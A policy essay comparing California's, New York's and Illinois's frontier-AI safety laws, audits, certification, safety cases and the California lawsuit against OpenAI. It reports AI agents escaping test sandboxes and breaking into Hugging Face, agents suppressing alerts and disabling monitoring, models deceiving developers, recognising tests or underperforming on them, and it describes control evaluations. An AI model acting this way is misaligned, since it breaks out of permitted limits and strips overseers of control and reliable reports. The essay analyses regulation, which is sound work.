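California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. All three laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but let them choose their own tests and danger thresholds. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

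### A safety plan the developer writes

New York's law resembles California's, but its wording is slightly stricter. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places the heaviest duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That computing threshold is ten times the European one.

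The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A medical chatbot that harmed 10,000 patients one at a time would fall outside the definition.

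The developer's plan must describe "in detail" how the company handles ten topics, including its danger thresholds, the security of its unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. SB 53, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires only a description of how a developer "approaches" its list of topics, so a vague statement of principle would be easier to defend in California.

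One of New York's ten topics is how the developer applies safeguards "based on the results of assessments". If a test misses a danger, the developer can therefore leave out the safeguard and still comply with its plan.

A developer that breaks its own plan faces a penalty in both states, which gives voluntary policies some legal force but also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that writes "we will review every account that asks about nerve agents" breaks its promise the first time it overlooks an account, so it has a reason to write "we will take appropriate steps against misuse" instead, which is hard to break. New York requires detailed plans, which should reduce this problem a little. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly weaken the plan.

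### What developers must say about their tests

When a large developer releases a new model in New York, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also state how much outside evaluators were involved, though it could lawfully report that none were. SB 53 requires similar summaries, according to the National Law Review.

New York's law doesn't mention the number of trials, how hard the evaluators tried, the detection rate or signs that the model recognised the test. A developer could report that its model gave no dangerous help in testing without saying whether testing involved 50 attempts or 50,000.

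New York could close this gap without passing another law. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it adopt rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. The office could, for instance, require developers to publish the number of trials and the known weaknesses of each test. This would take developers very little work, because they already have the information.

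The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". I think this clause could matter more for false assurance than anything else in the act. A company's sincere belief that its clean result proves safety is not enough, because the statement must also be reasonable. If a developer tested 520 prompts and announced that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, the attorney general could argue that no competent evaluator would draw that conclusion.

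Nobody has tested this reading in court. A judge might well accept that a company acted reasonably if its competitors all described their results the same way.

### What applies whatever the tests show

Some duties in the New York law don't depend on a model's score. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, large developers must send the new office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could reveal a problem before a model's release. The public won't see them, because the law exempts them from freedom of information requests.

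Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if it leads to death or bodily injury
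- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This list would miss many warning signs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, nobody was physically hurt. Under New York's definitions, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls. Even then, the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. That exclusion makes sense for tests of whether a model will lie, but a developer might try to stretch it to cover a cybersecurity test that went beyond its intended limits.

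New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must file their names, addresses, main owners and contact details, and the office will publish a list of registered companies. The filing contains nothing about safety. A customer who finds a company on the official list could easily mistake the listing for a licence, which would give them false assurance.

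### Illinois adds an audit

SB 315 is the first of these laws to require an outside check. Large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first audits will come a year after the rest of the law takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this gives the field about a year and a half from the law's passage to train auditors and build the infrastructure they need.

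| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| What large developers publish | Safety plan and summaries of risk assessments | The same | The same, plus audit results |
| What they send the state | Risk summaries, normally every three months, and incident reports | The same | Regular risk summaries and incident reports |
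| Required outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Who can sue over violations | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, then $3 million each | $1 million for the first, then $3 million each |

A compliance audit checks only whether a developer followed its own plan. Suppose the plan requires the developer to put 520 prompts to each new model and to add safeguards if more than five produce harmful output. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, counted correctly and followed its rule. The company would pass the audit even if the prompts were so easy that any dangerous model would pass the test. Reading "passed an independent audit" as "independently found to be safe" is an example of what financial auditors call the expectation gap.

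Even so, a compliance audit can catch a company that skips a test it promised to run, leaves out an embarrassing result or switches off a safeguard to save money. Without an auditor, the state would probably find out only from an employee or after an accident. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which summarises the bill as the legislature passed it, SB 315 also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. Readers are less likely to overestimate the audit if the published results include its limits.

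Illinois also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, similar to New York's. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would earn back a $1 million fine in about ten minutes, while the European Union's maximum of 3% of turnover would cost it $1.5 billion. The American limits apply to each violation, so repeated breaches could cost more. A large developer may worry more about publicity than about the fine.

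### Was the lighter law the better choice?

California's SB 1047 would have required an outside check before Illinois did, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025, and SB 53 was an attempt to put their recommendations into law. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", "very light-touch" and reliant on transparency to ensure safety.

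Supporters of SB 53, the lighter law, wanted to protect an important industry as well as the public. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law also protects whistleblowers, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

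He was right about the blueprint. New York and Illinois both enacted similar laws within ten months, and Illinois added an audit requirement that, according to MultiState, was dropped from the two earlier laws. A modest law that passes can make the next one easier to pass, while SB 1047, whatever its merits, protected nobody because it never became law.

SB 53, the lighter law, also has the advantage of not giving models official approval. A legally required outside check would carry the state's authority, so people might trust it more, even if the evaluators used tests that catch only a third of dangerous models.

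The case against SB 53, the lighter law, is that the state must rely on the developer's own account. The developer decides what to test, describes the results in its own words and judges whether it has followed its plan. If it leaves out an unfavourable result, the attorney general may never find out. The law lacks the protection that outside evaluators offer against selective reporting.

I think the critics have the better argument on enforcement. SB 53 bans misleading statements but doesn't assign anyone to check for them regularly. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* focuses that review on definitions, such as which models and developers count as "frontier", so the review may well not address the lack of outside checks.

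### Certification and protection from lawsuits

California addressed outside checks on AI again in September 2026, with two more measures. SB 813 concerns designated verification organisations, which certify AI systems. AB 1405 concerns AI auditors and what they have to disclose. Without disclosure, a certificate based on four days with a model could look the same as one based on six months inside the company.

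Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given developers protection from liability if they had their systems certified. Developers have little reason to invite an inspection that might embarrass them, and protection from lawsuits would give them one. If the certifier also required good safeguards, certified systems could be safer than they would have been otherwise.

Liability is one of the few pressures on a developer that doesn't depend on tests. Suppose a company faces a 5% chance of having to pay $200 million for harm its system causes, an expected cost of $10 million. Better monitoring would cost $3 million and reduce the chance to 2%, cutting the expected cost to $4 million. The company cuts its expected cost by $6 million by spending $3 million, so it buys the monitoring even if its model passed every test.

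If a certificate protects the company completely against such claims, the monitoring no longer saves it anything in damages. Unless the certifier requires monitoring, the company then has no financial reason to pay for it beyond protecting its reputation.

A weak test makes this worse because the flawed systems it misses also get certificates, which gives their developers less reason to add the safeguards those systems need. People harmed by these systems would also lose their claim to compensation because of a test that failed to detect the danger.

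The risk of giving certified companies legal protection depends on how strong the protection is. Letting a court treat a certificate as one piece of evidence that the company was careful does little harm, because the court can still hear from experts that the test was poor. A legal presumption that the company took reasonable care is riskier, because the injured person has to disprove it, probably with documents that only the company has. Full immunity is the most dangerous, because the quality of the test no longer matters in court.

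Certifiers may also compete for customers. If developers can choose their certifier and every certificate gives the same protection, they have a reason to pick the least demanding certifier, which tempts certifiers to lower their standards. Financial auditors face a similar temptation, but their approval doesn't normally make a client immune from lawsuits.

Liability is also an incomplete answer, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and a developer may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Four advocacy groups claim in a November 2026 lawsuit that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such an incident. The threat of a lawsuit can't replace safeguards against catastrophes, but that is no reason to weaken liability for smaller harms.

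### The White House Accord and federal law

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. It is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself illegal. OpenAI has already counted its limited pilot with embedded evaluators towards its commitments under the agreement.

It would be a mistake to leave a safeguard out of a binding rule because the companies had already promised it at the White House. They could later drop the promise or interpret it more loosely without breaking the rule. An official may still reasonably take a signature as a sign of good intentions.

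If a company publicly says it takes a precaution but doesn't, a state may be able to sue it for misleading the public, even if no AI law requires the precaution.

The federal government has also tried to limit what the states do. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order with that aim shortly before New York's governor signed the act. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override a state law.

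New York's RAISE Act allows for a federal incident-reporting system. Developers may report under a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules, but only if the state's office has designated it as substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that does this must send the state copies of its reports, and if it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks New York's law. It still has to publish its safety plan and summaries of its test results, because the arrangement covers only incident reporting.

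### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Both are general areas of law that long predate modern AI.

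Bonta alleges that OpenAI reassured the public with misleading claims about its testing. According to the complaint, the company said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to keep them from causing real damage. But Bonta claims that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. He also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies.

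The false assurance alleged in the complaint concerns whether OpenAI could run its tests without endangering anyone, rather than a misleading test score. A company can honestly but wrongly believe that its sandbox is secure, so the claim that OpenAI misled people may depend on exactly what it said and what it knew at the time.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor, but even those are relevant if OpenAI was telling the public at the time that its tests were under control.

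The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure, in October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If prosecutors use such disclosures as evidence, other developers may be less willing to publish their failures. This is a real drawback of the lawsuit, but it doesn't justify letting companies mislead people.

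Bonta says OpenAI hasn't been open enough. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, even a state that can demand documents has struggled to learn what happened in a company's tests. A regulator that receives only published summaries will know much less.

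OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Other developers' models also broke into real systems during tests, which may make the case look unfair, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's own statements were true.

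In the same month, four advocacy groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) goes further than Bonta's by claiming that no reliable method exists to control these systems. If a court agreed, better sandboxes and more careful press releases might not satisfy it.

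Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both OpenAI entities named in the case, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order to change how it tests could matter far more. A judge could require strong containment and constant monitoring in every dangerous test, whatever earlier tests of the model had shown. But such an order would bind only OpenAI, and Bonta would first have to prove his allegations.

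## How can a rule make developers justify what their tests are taken to show?

New York requires developers to summarise their risk assessments, and the European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to explain why a model's risks are acceptable. Neither specifies which assumptions a developer has to defend, so a company can write at length about its strongest evidence and pass over the weakest step in its reasoning. To prevent this, Barnett and Thiergart propose in *Declare and Justify* that developers be required to publish every assumption behind their evaluations and give reasons for each. Outside experts would then judge the reasons.

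### The assumptions a developer would declare

Three of the assumptions concern existing models. The developer would have to show that its threat model was complete, its proxy tasks were valid and its elicitation was good enough.

Another seven assumptions concern models the developer hasn't trained yet. Nobody can test those models, so developers test current ones for precursor abilities and use the results to forecast what future models will be able to do. The table gives Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 view of whether a developer could defend each assumption.

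| Assumption about future models | Could a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every threat the next models could pose | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for harm a model causes on its own |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | Possibly for misuse; unclear how for harm a model causes on its own |
| A model can't become dangerous without first gaining the precursors | Not rigorously |
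| Evaluators have brought out the precursor abilities | Possibly for misuse; unclear how for harm a model causes on its own |
| Enough extra training separates the precursors from the danger for a test to catch them | Not robustly |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers have to report it honestly |
| Evaluators can turn all this into accurate forecasts | Not without a track record, which nobody has |

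A model will probably learn to write simple programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. For most dangerous abilities, though, researchers can't say what has to come first. Evaluators could earn trust in their forecasts by being right several times, but models may become dangerous before there have been enough generations to test those forecasts. Tracking what goes into each model looks the most feasible, because developers know how much computing power, what data and which design changes they used.

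Experts who check the assumptions one at a time could still approve a weak conclusion, because small doubts add up. If the seven assumptions are independent, each would have to be about 99.3% likely for a reviewer to be 95% confident in the forecast. Reviewers should therefore also judge the conclusion as a whole.

### Would the rule amount to a ban?

Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if evaluations showed a high enough probability that a system was dangerous, or that its successors would become dangerous before adequate security was ready. They would also halt it if the developer had not listed its assumptions or could not justify them, even if no test had found anything wrong. Most company policies let work continue until a test finds a problem.

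Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that developers can't currently justify most of the forecasting assumptions. It is also hard to see how anyone could justify even the three basic ones for a system that might cause harm on its own. Barnett and Thiergart also say that work on high-risk systems should not continue unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". A regulator who applied this strictly would have to halt work on the most capable models now. Evaluations would probably continue, because they still provide useful information, but nobody could use them to argue that a system was safe.

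This position is consistent. If a company can't give a good reason to believe its next model will be safe, and a mistake could be catastrophic, it is reasonable to ask the company to wait.

But even legislators who favour a ban should vote on it directly, rather than impose it through a standard that no developer can meet. Otherwise, legislators might think they were voting for better documentation and only later discover that no developer could comply. The agency in charge would then come under strong pressure to accept weak justifications, and each acceptance would look like an official finding that a model was safe. An impossible standard could therefore create more false assurance than a lower one that the agency enforces.

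### Smaller permissions for weaker evidence

A regulator could instead allow a developer to do only what its evidence supports. This would apply Barnett and Thiergart's principle that a result without justified assumptions supports no conclusion beyond the specific tests.

A developer may be unable to defend the claim that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but able to defend a narrower claim. For example, it might show that 50 people without laboratory training who used the unfiltered model for six weeks made no more progress than a similar group with a search engine. That could support offering the model to amateurs through a monitored service, but not publishing the weights, because the study included no trained biologists and nobody who had retrained the model.

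Developers can also gather evidence in smaller steps. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while smaller runs and evaluations tested its safeguards and the models' behaviour. It paused again in September, after one of its models got around network restrictions. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

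A halt can evidently be short if there is a specific problem to fix. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had enough evidence to continue, and a legal rule would have to give that decision to someone else.

Small steps work less well for some dangers than for others. A small training run is a guide to a large one only if the bad behaviour appears at small scale first, which is the precursor assumption again. A limited release exposes fewer people to rare dangers but reveals little about them. If one user in 100,000 would try to build a weapon, a release to 1,000 randomly chosen users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, so a trial without incident would be almost no evidence that the model is safe to release to everyone. Limited releases reveal more about common harms. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues recommend real-world trials of AI's effects on mental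 health, with a gradual rollout like that of a new medicine.

### What a safety case adds

*Declare and Justify* covers only the part of a developer's reasoning that depends on evaluations, while a safety case covers all of it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where accidents can kill many people, such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI and argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training) as well as to deploy.

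A typical safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A developer might claim that offering a model in a chat window gives amateurs no significant help with biological weapons. It could argue that filters block nearly all dangerous requests, that monitoring catches people who get past the filters, and that staff close those accounts quickly. Red-teaming results would support the first point, and records of how fast staff responded to past alerts would support the last. A critic can challenge a particular step, for instance by showing that staff take three days to close an account when a user needs only one day to get dangerous help. A table of benchmark scores gives the critic much less to challenge, because it doesn't show which conclusion depends on which score.

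### Arguing that safeguards will stop the harm

Until recently, developers mostly relied on a simpler "inability argument", that a model is safe to release if it can't do dangerous things. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in January 2025 that this argument was becoming harder to make. One example was Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview model could fix 75% of the errors in the benchmark's laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

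OpenAI can no longer make that argument about hacking, because it has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. It now has to argue that its safeguards will stop the model, or the people using it, from causing harm.

Evaluators can test that argument with control evaluations, in which they assume the model is trying to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris compares this to the security of a bank, which expects a few of its tellers to be dishonest and so makes theft difficult for all of them. Human red-teamers, often with help from AI, work out how the model might get around the safeguards if it were hostile, and the evaluators check whether it could carry out the plan.

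The developer no longer has to prove that its model is aligned, which is an advantage. But the red-teamers have to find the tricks the model would use, so the problem of elicitation returns in another form. A safeguard also protects people only while it is in place. If someone steals the weights, an argument that the model is incapable of causing harm might still hold, but one that relies on the company's monitoring would fail immediately.

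Developers can also overestimate what several safeguards achieve together. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and a monitor misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous request in 2,000 gets past both. If the monitor also misses every request the filter misses, one in 100 does. A developer that multiplies the two rates in its safety case has to show that the safeguards fail for different reasons.

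### OpenAI's plan for safety cases before training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, summarises the goal as being able to make a proper safety case before training. OpenAI was more cautious, calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledging that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Aiming for a safety case before training is still an important change, because one written just before release comes too late for a model that can do damage during training.

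The guidelines ask for safeguards in alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set the levels of recognition that would block further progress. They should also keep records of what agents did that nobody can alter. thezvi lists organisational steps, such as written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

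These guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and left out internal use and public release. In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders check part of the reasoning, since Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that its first embedded assessments complement its safety cases.

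thezvi thinks that the September guidelines would be a great improvement but would not add up to a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He would like an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is a good suggestion. If a sandbox has blocked 50 escape attempts, the sandbox is working, but the model also keeps trying to get out, and a record of successful escapes alone would hide that.

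### When a safety case is only paperwork

A company that writes its own safety case usually knows which conclusion it wants. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork. A better template would not have helped much if the people filling it in weren't looking for danger.

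David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. thezvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and agrees that people determined to get around a rule will manage it. Although a law can't create a good safety culture, it could make a bad one more visible, for example by requiring the developer to name the observations that would prove its case wrong and to publish the strongest objections from its own staff.

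A regulator could also test the reviewers by sending them safety cases with serious gaps deliberately inserted and checking whether they find them. If reviewers approved five out of ten such cases, their approval of a real one would be weak evidence that it was sound.

Reviewers also need some agreement on what counts as an adequate justification. OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Their engineers know a great deal about testing, so the body could usefully describe good methods, but it shouldn't decide whether the founding companies' justifications are good enough.

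### What a report would have to disclose

Reviewers can't judge an argument if the report leaves out how the evaluators worked. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of information to accompany each evaluation. Three principles apply throughout: evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations. The card then covers six topics:

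- who the evaluators were, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result will be out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- who selected and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these nine items, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.30 for limitations but only 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment. None of the reports gave criteria for when its results would be obsolete. Of 21 governance documents, including laws and policies, only two required or recommended disclosing the evaluators' access and resources. The scores measure how much a report disclosed, so a poor evaluation with a frank report would score well.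 More recent reports may be better.

Canada's AI Safety Institute gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published through ISED, the government's industry department. The institute asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the model's exact version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better.

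A confidence interval covers only the chance variation in which questions the evaluators asked. It doesn't allow for weak elicitation or for a model that recognised the test. A detection rate would be more useful to a regulator interpreting a clean result, but ISED does not ask for one.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as methods that defeat a model's safeguards or test questions about making weapons. ISED also advises evaluators to hold back some of their test questions so that developers can't train on them. It suggests giving more detail to trusted bodies than to the public, and describing how evaluators built a dataset even if the dataset itself stays secret. ISED warns that rigid reporting standards could encourage gaming. Staufer and colleagues add that a fuller report takes time that a small team might otherwise spend on testing.

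### Limiting the weight of a test in law

More disclosure doesn't help if the law treats a test as proof of something no test can show. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want legal texts to specify what behavioural tests, documents and red-teaming can establish, and to require evidence beyond these for claims that are harder to prove, such as that a system has no hidden objective.

For these harder claims, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. They would begin with a voluntary pilot, in which a developer makes a claim such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons" and supports it in three ways besides the usual refusal rates. The developer trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise from the model's internal activity whether a request seeks such help. It uses activation patching, which changes parts of that activity, to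 find the components that the refusal depends on. It also compares the model before and after safety training to check that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An outside verifier then tries to reproduce all three results inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum standards in advance. For example, the probe must score at least 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The verifier publishes the outcome even if the attempt fails.

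The technology is not ready for the largest models, which matter most. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller-scale patching could work in secure environments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They call full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters "aspirational", because current secure environments can't run such large models efficiently enough. Comparing a model with its version from before safety training is also difficult, because developers don't want to share that version.

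The pilot is also limited to claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples, such as that a model refuses certain requests. This excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective, which is the main one that Seth and Sankarapu say ordinary tests can't support. A successful pilot would show that outsiders can reproduce this sort of evidence, but the hardest claim would remain untested.

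Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that the evidence could itself become falsely reassuring. A probe may work without measuring what matters for safety, and a developer could train a model to produce tidy internal signals. They hope three different methods will be harder to game than one. If the pilot can't make the evidence reproducible, they want lawmakers to narrow the claims developers have to prove, which is more sensible than accepting weaker proof.

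### Rewriting one clause

The wording in this example is illustrative. No legislature has adopted it, and a real statute would also need definitions and penalties. It starts from a simple duty:

> A developer shall test the model before release.

A company could comply by asking the model ten easy questions. The first change sets the **scope**:

> (1) Before release, a developer shall test the model for each harm on the regulator's list and for any other serious harm it can foresee. It shall test the model with the tools that users will have, both with and without its safeguards, and shall state which users and uses the test represents.

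The developer could still draw any conclusion it liked from the result. The next paragraph makes it declare its **assumptions**, but replaces Barnett and Thiergart's halt with a narrower claim:

> (2) The developer shall list the assumptions that connect the result to its conclusion, and give its evidence for each. If it cannot justify an assumption, the developer shall narrow the conclusion until it no longer depends on that assumption. An expert appointed by the regulator shall publish an opinion on the assumptions and on the conclusion as a whole.

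A reader would now know what the developer had assumed, but not how often the test finds a real danger. The clause therefore needs an estimated **detection rate**:

> (3) The developer shall estimate the probability that the test would have revealed the danger if it existed, give the range of uncertainty, and explain its method. The regulator shall use the low end of the range. If the developer gives no estimate, the regulator shall use zero.

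If the detection rate is zero, a clean result does not change the estimated risk. This is harsh, but otherwise "unknown" would be the easiest answer for developers to give. The low end of the range also matters, because Anthropic's four exercises with planted flaws are compatible with a detection rate as low as 19%. Running more of these exercises would narrow the range, which gives developers a reason to do so. The appointed expert should choose which flaws to plant, because a developer could raise its detection rate by planting obvious ones.

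Even a good result becomes less reliable as the model and its uses change, so the next paragraph adds an **expiry date**:

> (4) The result expires six months after the test. It expires sooner if the developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or offers it to a new group of users, or if credible evidence emerges of a serious failure that the test did not cover.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, and then restored access to a limited group. Under paragraph 4, the earlier results would have expired as soon as credible evidence of a serious failure emerged, and OpenAI could not have relied on them again without a new test. The European Code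 also requires updates after such discoveries, but only once the developer accepts that its justification no longer holds.

The last paragraph **bars the developer from presenting a clean result as proof of safety**:

> (5) A developer shall not cite a clean result as proof that the model is safe. Whenever it cites the result, it shall also give the scope, the estimated detection rate and the expiry date.

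A developer could still write: "We found no significant help with biological weapons. We estimate that our test would have found such help at least 40% of the time. This result expires on 1 June." An official summarizing this for a minister would have to leave out the 40% deliberately. In the United States, a ban on certain public statements might face a free-speech challenge. A legislature could reduce that risk by applying paragraph 5 only to what developers tell the regulator, and relying on existing law against misleading claims to cover their other statements.

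## Which safeguards can the law require whatever the tests show?

A developer that honestly reports a 40% detection rate has told the regulator how little its clean result proves, but the public still needs protection from whatever the test missed. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't reasonably be the only trigger for precautions, and that regulation should require other safety measures too. In their view, a developer must act when a bad result appears, if not sooner, and waiting for one may be dangerous.

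A law can let test results add safeguards but never remove the default ones. For example, every covered model might need secure weights and monitoring, and a model that did worryingly well on biology tests would also need identity checks for its users. If the tests missed the danger, the model would lack the identity checks but would still have secure weights and monitoring.

Default safeguards make sense where missing a danger would cause serious harm and the tests' detection rate is low or unknown. A travel chatbot that sometimes names the wrong platform doesn't need them, because testers will probably notice the error, and if they don't, only a few people will miss a train.

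### What could trigger the duties instead of a test?

A law can't sensibly demand the same security from a student project as from OpenAI, so it needs a way to decide which models to cover. European and New York law both use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can estimate this before training starts, so duties can apply during training. A model also can't lower the figure by deliberately underperforming on tests.

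But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Barnett and Thiergart note that better algorithms and later improvements can make a model dangerous without any increase in training compute. Suppose algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a rate that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses as an example. After three years, a developer could use about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁶, which would put the new model below both the New York and the European thresholds. Regulators can lower the thresholds, but each reduction covers more harmless models.

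The law could also require safeguards based on the number of users. This suits harms that add up, such as slightly bad medical advice given to millions of people. But it would miss a dangerous model with few or no users, like the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and cover a popular app that only corrects spelling.

Duties could also begin when a model gets access to tools, such as the internet, a company's code or a bank account. One threshold in Anthropic's policy depends partly on access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they also have a moderate ability to act on their own and evade notice. An access trigger misses harm that needs only words, such as advice on making a weapon. It also fails if the developer is wrong about the access, as Anthropic was when it told its models they had no internet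 connection. Because so many products now use tools, an access trigger could cover nearly all of them.

A law could apply its duties to any model that meets at least one of these conditions. It would then miss fewer dangerous models than a law that used any one condition alone, but it would also cover more safe ones.

### Safety margins and secure weights

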